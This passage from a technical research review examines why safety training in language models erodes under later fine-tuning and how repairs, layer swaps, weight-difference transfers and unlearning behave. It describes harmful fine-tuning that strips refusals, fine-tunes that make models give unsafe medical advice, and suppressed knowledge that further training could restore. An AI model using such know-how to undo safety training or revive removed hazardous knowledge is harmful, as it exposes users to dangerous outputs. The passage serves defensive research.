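Here σ is the logistic function, and the two probabilities are the ones that the original aligned model and the model being trained assign to the token. The weight w_t starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely. β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has raised a token's log-probability by 1, the gradient falls to 24% of its unweighted size at tokens two to five, but only to 95% at later tokens.

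With this constraint, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies after the dialogue task was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were nearly as good. Performance dropped more in mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Even after training on deliberately harmful data, the constraint reduced the rate of harmful replies from about 80–90% to at most 11%.

This is strong evidence that the opening tokens matter for durability. We can infer little about layers from it, because the constraint applies to the network's output. The early and late layers must still work together to keep the opening probabilities steady, whether the late change is portable or state-dependent.

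Bach and colleagues offer one of two explanations for why the effects of safety training stay near the start of a reply. They argue that training on text one token at a time gives early tokens stronger gradients, because these tokens have shorter chains of dependence and influence everything that follows. Their support comes mainly from the form of the loss and the differences between models at each token position, rather than from gradients measured during safety training. Their position analysis also compares the Llama-3.1 base model with the Llama-3 Instruct model, which wasn't trained from it.

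Qi, Panda and colleagues point to the training data instead. People rarely write examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses, and a model that reliably refuses from the first word rarely produces such replies during reinforcement learning. The researchers added 256 of these examples to further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the usual loss. Among replies that had already begun harmfully, the share that continued harmfully fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. Such a large improvement from so few examples suggests that the main obstacle is missing data rather than the usual loss.

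The order and choice of training examples can also extend the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged preference training with standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a response, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly.

*Any-Depth Alignment* inserts assistant headers into replies, and the results suggest that models still detect harm deep into a reply even when they don't act on it. The signal needed for refusal may therefore still be available at that point.

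Safety that extends further into the reply appears to survive later fine-tuning better. The model trained on the 256 recovery examples lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Bach and colleagues' method penalises tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. After fine-tuning on Dolly, it cut harmful replies from 25.3% to 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.4% to 4.4% for Llama-2-7B. But the method also trains the model to imitate an exaggerated version of the aligned model, so extending safety further into the reply may not explain all of the gain.

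### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute fragility to the difference in size between the pretraining data and the alignment data. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since better prediction allows shorter codes. When new data arrives, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

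|D| × (change in the model's distance from D) ≈ constant

They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. In their experiments, performance on the alignment task dropped quickly at first, then levelled off near that of the pretrained model. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

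The theorem describes a model trained on the combined datasets, but real fine-tuning happens in sequence, usually without the pretraining data. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent, so it cannot account for the effect of dataset similarity that Hsiung and colleagues report.

Their results allow a rough check of the prediction about size. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model with all the safety data rose from 3.3% to 32.3% harmful replies, a little over halfway to the 55.3% of the model trained without safety data. This is consistent with a pull towards unsafe behaviour. But the rise was 29 points with all 7,700 safety examples and about 35 points with either 5,000 or 1,000 randomly chosen ones, so the amount of safety data affected the rate of harmful replies before Alpaca much more than the increase afterwards. This doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, because the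 rate of harmful replies isn't the distance in the theorem, but it does suggest that dataset size alone explains little of the loss of safety in practice.

They don't mention layers in their theory either. If later training pulls the whole network towards the base model, both the early and late layers will move. In the transplants by Zong and colleagues, reverting either half of RealSafe removed more than half of its refusals. Partly reverting both halves could therefore weaken refusal considerably, and we couldn't tell from that which half was responsible.

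### Crossing a model with its own later fine-tune

A variant of Zhou's four-cell test could locate the changes that weaken refusals. Let S be a safety-tuned model and F the same model after a later harmless fine-tune that weakened its refusals. A researcher would split both at the same layer, combine the early layers of each with the late layers of the other, and run the two hybrids on the same harmful requests.

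| S early layers, F late layers | F early layers, S late layers | Most direct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal returns | Refusal stays weak | The early state drifted, and the late weights still work |
| Refusal stays weak | Refusal returns | Training damaged the late weights |
| Refusal returns | Refusal returns | The damage needs both changes together |
| Refusal stays weak | Refusal stays weak | Either change is enough to cause the damage |

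Suppose S refuses 95% of harmful requests and F refuses 60%. If restoring the early layers brings refusal to 90% and restoring the late layers brings it only to 65%, drift in the early layers accounts for most of the loss.

Even that result wouldn't prove that safety training had made a state-dependent late change. The late layers may never have learned anything about refusal, and restoring the early layers would then work for a simpler reason. Testing this also requires the original base model, B. If combining the early layers of S with the late layers of B produces refusals just as well, the late change hardly matters. If it doesn't, and the late layers of S also have little effect when run on the early state of B, the late change is state-dependent and the drift has removed the state it relies on.

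The durability studies by Qi, Hsiung, Bach and their colleagues mainly compare the behaviour of complete models, which can't separate these outcomes. The freezing experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer. Freezing worked against small amounts of harmful data, as one would expect if drift in the lower layers normally causes part of the damage. It failed against larger amounts, which suggests that changes in the upper layers can be enough to cause the damage by themselves. But freezing also forces training to find a different solution than it normally would. Crossing the layers after an ordinary fine-tune avoids that problem.

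Experiments with the hybrids would need to take the usual precautions of including harmless requests, trying several different cuts and counting refusals over whole replies. Adding random weight changes of the same size to S would also show how much any disturbance of that size reduces refusal.

The same pair of models could test the explanation based on response tokens. S would write the first five tokens of each reply. F would then process the prompt and those tokens itself and write the rest. If this restored most refusals, the damage would be mainly in how replies begin. The layer swap could then show whether changes in the early or the late layers caused that damage.

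## Editing, transferring and removing learned behaviour

A developer who knows which layers a later fine-tune damaged still has to decide where to repair the model, because the layers where a behaviour shows up are often not the best ones to edit. Whether editing only the late layers is enough also depends on whether the change there is portable or state-dependent.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

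In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps with changing it. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it completed correctly, such as the country a city is in. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name so that the model can no longer recall the fact. The method then restores the clean outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

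They then used an editing method called ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer instead. The score for each edit was the rise in the new answer's probability p, as a share of the largest possible rise:

score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits at a given layer generally did not work better on the facts traced to that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

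A ceiling effect probably explains part of this. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same result for other editing methods, measures and models. When they designed a version of the editing task that closely matched the tracing procedure, tracing predicted success somewhat better, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

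The residual stream may explain why an edit can work away from where a fact is stored. An edit at layer 6 adds the new answer to the stream, and later layers can carry it to the output even if the old answer comes from layer 17. The same may be true of refusal. If the original late layers can turn an altered state into a refusal, as they did in some of the transplants, an edit in the middle of the network could control refusal even when the largest difference between the models is near the end.

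More precise localisation might still help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that a method that selects individual neurons is better than other locate-then-edit methods at changing the intended fact and leaving unrelated facts alone, though the edited model's text is somewhat less fluent. This is compatible with the GPT-J results, which concern whole layers and one way of locating facts.

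### What a successful edit reveals about location

Inferring a behaviour's location from a successful edit is also risky. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined a method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, picks the 16 whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a "truthful" direction to the outputs of those heads. The edit worked much better at the chosen heads than at random ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located there.

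But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the directions, so it may just have found poor directions for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using rank-one LoRA and pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training without any restriction on the heads, but editing a random set of 16 often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

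An optimised edit can create a behaviour where the model never had it, so these results don't show that every head has the same function in the unedited model. But they mean that a successful repair at layer 12 is weak evidence that the damage was there.

Some developers use localisation to restrict training. They find the components that matter for a task and fine-tune only those. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026). On arithmetic, training only the 800 most important components gave better accuracy than training all the weights, but it had no substantial advantage over training 800 random components.

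Their explanation is that the components a task relies on change during training. When they trained all the weights, these components shifted considerably, especially in attention. They got much better results by locating the components after a full fine-tune, then going back and training only those. Components located in the original model may therefore not be the ones that matter after training. This would be a particular problem for a state-dependent change, because if a behaviour normally needs matching changes in the early and late layers, freezing either part rules out the usual solution.

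Copying activations and copying weights can also identify different components in the same pair of models. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models on formatting instructions, such as writing only in capital letters. Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to feed-forward neurons in the early layers. On the capitals task, restoring the important middle heads in the base model brought back little of the behaviour, while restoring the early neurons brought back much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the heads mostly collect and pass on a signal that the early neurons help to create.

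Restoring late neurons also recovered much of the behaviour, so part of the late change may be transferable. But capital letters are an easy case, since the late neurons might need little from the base state beyond the words of the instruction.

Sun and colleagues used the weight-based map to merge two fine-tunes of Llama-2-13B, one for code and one for instructions. They used it to decide how much each fine-tune should contribute to each component of the merged model. The merged model scored 54.0 on instruction following, compared with 40.3 for a plain average of the two fine-tunes' weights. Localisation can therefore help developers change a model, at least when it tests the weights they plan to move.

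### Edits that change the input to later layers

Editing one layer changes the state that later layers receive, so a method that edits several layers has to account for this. *LLM-VA* (2026) edits feed-forward weights so that a model's decision to answer depends on its assessment of whether the request is safe. Each edit shifts the directions that later layers use for both judgments, so the method measures the directions again after each round and repeats the edit.

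*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned model that has become less safe. This should work if the fine-tuned model's later layers still respond to that direction, but it may not be enough if fine-tuning has changed how they respond.

### Pasting attention heads from a clean model

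A 2026 forum post describes repairing a harmful model by replacing activations in it with those of a clean one. The harmful model was a LoRA fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gave bad medical advice, and the clean model was the original Instruct model. The author divided the network into 1,008 parts (784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward blocks), then searched for parts whose clean activations moved the harmful model towards safe answers on multiple-choice questions without reducing its accuracy in science.

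The search selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. To apply the repair, the author ran both models on the same prompt and copied the clean model's outputs at those heads into the harmful model. An automated judge then rated answers to 36 new medical questions without being given the method that produced each answer.

| Model or repair | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
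| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 pasted heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Examples of safe answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Single direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for safe answers | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The pasted heads nearly matched the clean model, while removing a single direction left half of the answers unsafe. However, the pasted heads supply much more information, because they carry the clean model's response to each question, while the direction is one fixed vector. Adding a few safe examples to the prompt also worked much better than removing the direction.

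As with any activation patch, the pasted outputs also reflect the clean model's earlier layers, so the result doesn't show that the 17 heads themselves were damaged. According to the post, the LoRA matrices were in the feed-forward blocks, but the search selected only attention heads. The best place to control the behaviour was apparently not where training had changed the weights.

The harmful model kept its own weights after layer 19, but those layers mostly produced safe answers once they received a better state. This suggests that any harmful change in these late layers either depended largely on the earlier state or mattered little.

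This work is exploratory, uses one training seed and few questions, and hasn't been peer reviewed. After the author adjusted the search, a similar repair on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. Using the repair requires keeping both models in memory, so developers can't yet build it into a single model.

### Adding a weight difference to another model

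Developers can also transfer learned behaviour without choosing particular components. They subtract the base model's weights from the post-trained model's, then add the difference to another model with the same architecture:

Δ = W_post-trained − W_base

W_new = W_target + Δ

To see how this depends on the state, treat a layer as a single matrix and let h be the state that reaches it in the new model:

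W_new h = W_target h + Δh

A transferred weight difference Δ contributes Δh to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input, so the same difference can have different effects in different models. But transferring the weight differences for all layers includes the early changes, which may produce the state that the late changes need. Late changes that depend on earlier computation can therefore still work after a full transfer.

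| What the developer transfers | If the late change is portable | If the late change is state-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers only, to the same base model | Most of the late effect should transfer | Much of the late effect should be lost |
| All layers, to a close relative of the base model | Should work | Should work |
| All layers, to a distant version | Should work if that version produces a usable state | May fail if the early changes no longer produce the right state |

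In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the whole change that instruction tuning made to Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. This raised the base model's instruction-following score from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Meta's own 3.1 Instruct model. On competition mathematics, the score rose only from 19.3 to 29.9, far below the 50.3 of 3.1 Instruct. The transfer did not fail here, because 3.0 Instruct, the source of the tuning, scored only 28.8 itself.

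Lin and colleagues tested how far apart the models can be. They took five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data, and added each resulting weight change to the other checkpoints. The table shows the final checkpoint's accuracy on school mathematics.

| Source of the weight difference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| Direct fine-tuning of the final checkpoint | 75.5 |
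| Middle of the second training stage | 77.1 |
| End of the first stage | 70.3 |
| First stage, after 600,000 steps | 17.3 |
| First stage, after 300,000 steps | 19.6 |

A weight difference from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as direct fine-tuning, while one from a distant checkpoint destroyed most of the existing skill. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models have linear mode connectivity, which means that every model on the straight line between their weights also performs well. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tunes of one pretrained model often have this property, because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance.

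The failed transfers fit the idea that learned changes depend on the states they developed with. But the differences cover every layer, so the failures don't show that the late changes depend on those states. The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, and a model could keep these abilities while losing some of its refusals. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), another paper on moving fine-tuning to new versions without retraining, also calls for continued checks on the updated models.

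Mixing post-trained layers with layers derived from the base model comes closer to testing dependence. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller "student" model by keeping about half of a base model's layers and teaching it to imitate the original. They then replaced student layers with the corresponding layers from a post-trained model. Reasoning and instruction following collapsed when the mixed model had only a small or moderate number of post-trained layers, and recovered as they added more.

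They take the recovery as evidence that base and post-trained models are partly compatible. The early collapse also looks like state-dependence, but the student's layers had to do the work of a larger network, which could disturb the state for reasons unrelated to post-training. They found more compatibility when they added the weight change from training the base student to students that started from post-trained models. On mathematics, this worked about as well as training each student separately, so a change learned in the base model can work in a post-trained network.

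### Weight differences that restore safety

Some developers use the same arithmetic to repair safety. The method in *LSSF* (2026) starts from a model that harmful fine-tuning has made unsafe, and computes a safety vector:

δ = W_safe − W_unsafe

The method then adds a low-rank part of this vector to a model that has lost some of its safety through ordinary fine-tuning. It leaves out the rest because harmful fine-tuning also produces a component that damages general performance. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that useful and harmful training share many of the same directions in weight space.

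*EnchTable* (2025) also derives a safety vector from a model trained on harmful data. It argues that simply adding weight differences is too unstable and generalises poorly, so its method constrains the harmful training and scales the vector to reduce interference with the downstream task.

Reversing a harmful fine-tune with a vector like this isn't necessarily the same as repeating the original safety training. A successful repair also fits both accounts, unless the developer adds only the late part of the vector. The hybrids are still the closest tests of late-only transfer. In them, the late change carried over fully for OpenMath2's mathematics, partly for refusal in the RealSafe pair, and hardly at all for refusal in the Llama pair.

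### Swapping layers for safety in several languages

In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) combined layers from two fine-tunes of the same model, a safety expert and a language expert. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both already instruction-tuned. They trained the safety expert on 2,000 English safety examples and each language expert on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu.

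For Llama, a fixed swap took the first eight and last four layers from the language expert and the 20 layers in between from the safety expert. For Qwen, it took the first four and last eight layers from the language expert. Shin and Hwang also developed an automatic version that chooses or blends layers according to how much they changed in each expert. In the table, the figures for unsafe replies and mathematics are averages over the four languages. The two numbers for unsafe replies come from two automated judges.

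| Model | Llama: unsafe replies (%) | Llama: mathematics (%) | Qwen: unsafe replies (%) | Qwen: mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0 / 32.6 | 51.5 | 41.4 / 22.2 | 52.8 |
| Language expert | 53.9 / 37.8 | 48.8 | 51.9 / 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Safety expert | 24.2 / 16.0 | 48.7 | 41.3 / 21.6 | 54.2 |
| Fixed swap | 31.5 / 21.2 | 49.6 | 40.0 / 21.5 | 55.9 |
| Automatic layer swap | 31.4 / 18.7 | 50.2 | 38.1 / 21.5 | 55.4 |

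In Llama, the fixed swap closed about three quarters of the safety gap between the language expert and the safety expert. The safety expert's middle layers evidently worked with input from the language expert's early layers, and the language expert's final layers didn't undo the benefit. This suggests that the safety expert's middle layers don't depend strongly on its own early layers.

But both experts came from an Instruct model that already refused many harmful requests. Its earlier safety training may have built the state that the middle layers needed, and both fine-tunes may have left that state mostly unchanged. The swap also removed the language expert's middle layers, and those layers could have caused some of the unsafe replies. This seems to matter for Qwen, where English safety training barely improved average safety, yet the swap still brought the language expert back to about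 the starting model's level. Putting the starting model's middle layers into the language expert would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the language expert's own layers.

Shin and Hwang also report a trade-off between safety and general ability when they move the boundaries of the swap. For Llama in Bengali, taking six early and two late layers from the language expert gave 19.4% unsafe replies and an average of 41.9 on three tests of ability. Taking ten early and four late layers gave 25.7% and 43.9, but taking six early and four late was better on both measures, at 17.8% and 44.1. Using more of the language expert's early layers clearly reduced safety but didn't consistently improve ability.

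### Suppressing knowledge and removing it

Unlearning is training that tries to remove knowledge or a skill from a model while preserving the rest. Developers often judge it by whether the model can still answer questions on the subject, but a model may fail either because it no longer computes the answer or because its late layers stop the answer from reaching the output.

In the toy model with an early signal and a late gain, setting the gain to zero removes the behaviour completely but leaves the signal in place, so further training has to change only one number to bring the behaviour back. If unlearning removes the signal instead, further training has to rebuild the computation that produced it. The two models would get the same score immediately after unlearning, but the unlearning would probably be much easier to reverse in the first.

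A late suppressor can also be portable or state-dependent, which affects how well it survives harmless fine-tuning. Neither kind removes the early computation, so a suppressor that survives may still be easy to train away.

Chen and colleagues tested unlearning on biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of potentially hazardous knowledge, and on induction, which is continuing a repeated pattern. They trained all the weights, randomly chosen components, or the components that seemed most important for the task. Accuracy on other questions measured how much general ability remained.

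| Weights trained | Biology: wrong answers (%) | Biology: accuracy on other questions (%) | Induction: wrong answers (%) | Induction: accuracy on other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Random components | 71.6 | 44.1 | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Located components | 73.6 | 45.7 | 95.5 | 36.7 |

Choosing the components by location beat a random choice by two percentage points on biology and by 0.3 points on induction. Chen and colleagues argue that localisation helps more with facts because facts are mostly stored in feed-forward blocks, whose role changes less during training. The larger gain on biology fits this explanation, but two points is a small difference.

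The biology score also can't show whether the knowledge is gone. WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing gives an error rate of about 75%. The unlearned model's error rate is close to that, at 73.6%, but a model that still computed the answers and suppressed them would also be close. The scores describe the model straight after unlearning, so they don't show how it would respond to more training.

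Researchers can investigate this safely with invented facts, such as the birthplaces of fictional people. They can teach a model these facts, train it to unlearn them, then combine the unlearned model's early layers with the late layers from before unlearning. If the answers return, much of the early computation has survived. If they don't, unlearning may have removed it, or the hybrid may work badly. To tell these apart, researchers also need to test the hybrid on facts they never tried to remove.

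A retraining test would reteach the unlearned model some of the invented facts and test it on the others. If the facts are unrelated, the model can't infer one from another, so recovering the facts it wasn't retaught would mean that the weights still contained them. A model that had never learned any of the facts should go through the same retraining as a control.

A developer could also train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs, a form of distillation. If those outputs never reveal the removed knowledge, the new model shouldn't learn it, even if the old model still computes it internally. The student models in *Thinking at the Right Size* start with copies of the teacher's layers and are trained partly to match its hidden states. This saves computation, but it could copy the knowledge that survives in early layers along with the late-layer changes that suppress it. To avoid this,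 the new model would need to start from scratch, or from a model that never had the knowledge, and learn only from outputs.

Filtering the pretraining data is more direct, because it is meant to keep the model from learning the material. If that worked, the model would have no intact early computation behind a suppressed output. But filters can miss relevant text or remove useful text, and the material may still appear in a prompt or in later training. Filtering also can't repair an existing model, and both pretraining and distillation from scratch take far more compute than a small edit.

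### Checks for an edited model

An editor who changes the late layers should compare the edited layers with the originals on two early states, one from the model under repair and one from its base model, as in the four-cell test. The comparison should measure the behaviour itself, for example by the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. If the repair works only on the repaired model's early state, it may fail once further training moves the early layers back towards the base model. Similarly, the editor can test an early edit with both sets of late layers.

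Freely written replies need testing too, because a large change in a margin may hardly affect them. In another experiment from the forum post, adding the harmful direction to the clean model reduced the margin in favour of safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2. The model's written answers did not switch completely to harmful advice, however. Nine of 15 were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 after adding a random direction of the same size. Only two were unsafe, compared with one with the random direction.

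People also need to check automated ratings of written replies. In Shin and Hwang's tests of the original Llama model in Swahili, one automated judge rated 55.9% of replies unsafe and the other 14.7%. On a sample of 50 Swahili prompts, the judges agreed with human ratings 64% and 70% of the time.

To look for side effects, the editor should test general ability, count refusals of harmless requests, and compare the results with those of a random edit of the same size. Accuracy alone can miss a change. The 17 pasted heads left accuracy on science questions at 100% but raised the margin for the correct answers by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for 17 random parts. The repair therefore affected more than medical advice.

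Finally, the editor should fine-tune both the edited model and an unedited one on the same ordinary, harmless data, then repeat all of these tests. In a hypothetical case, an edit cuts harmful replies from 30% to 5%, but after fine-tuning the rate rises back to 28%, compared with 31% for the unedited model. A customer who trained the edited model further would get almost none of the edit's benefit.
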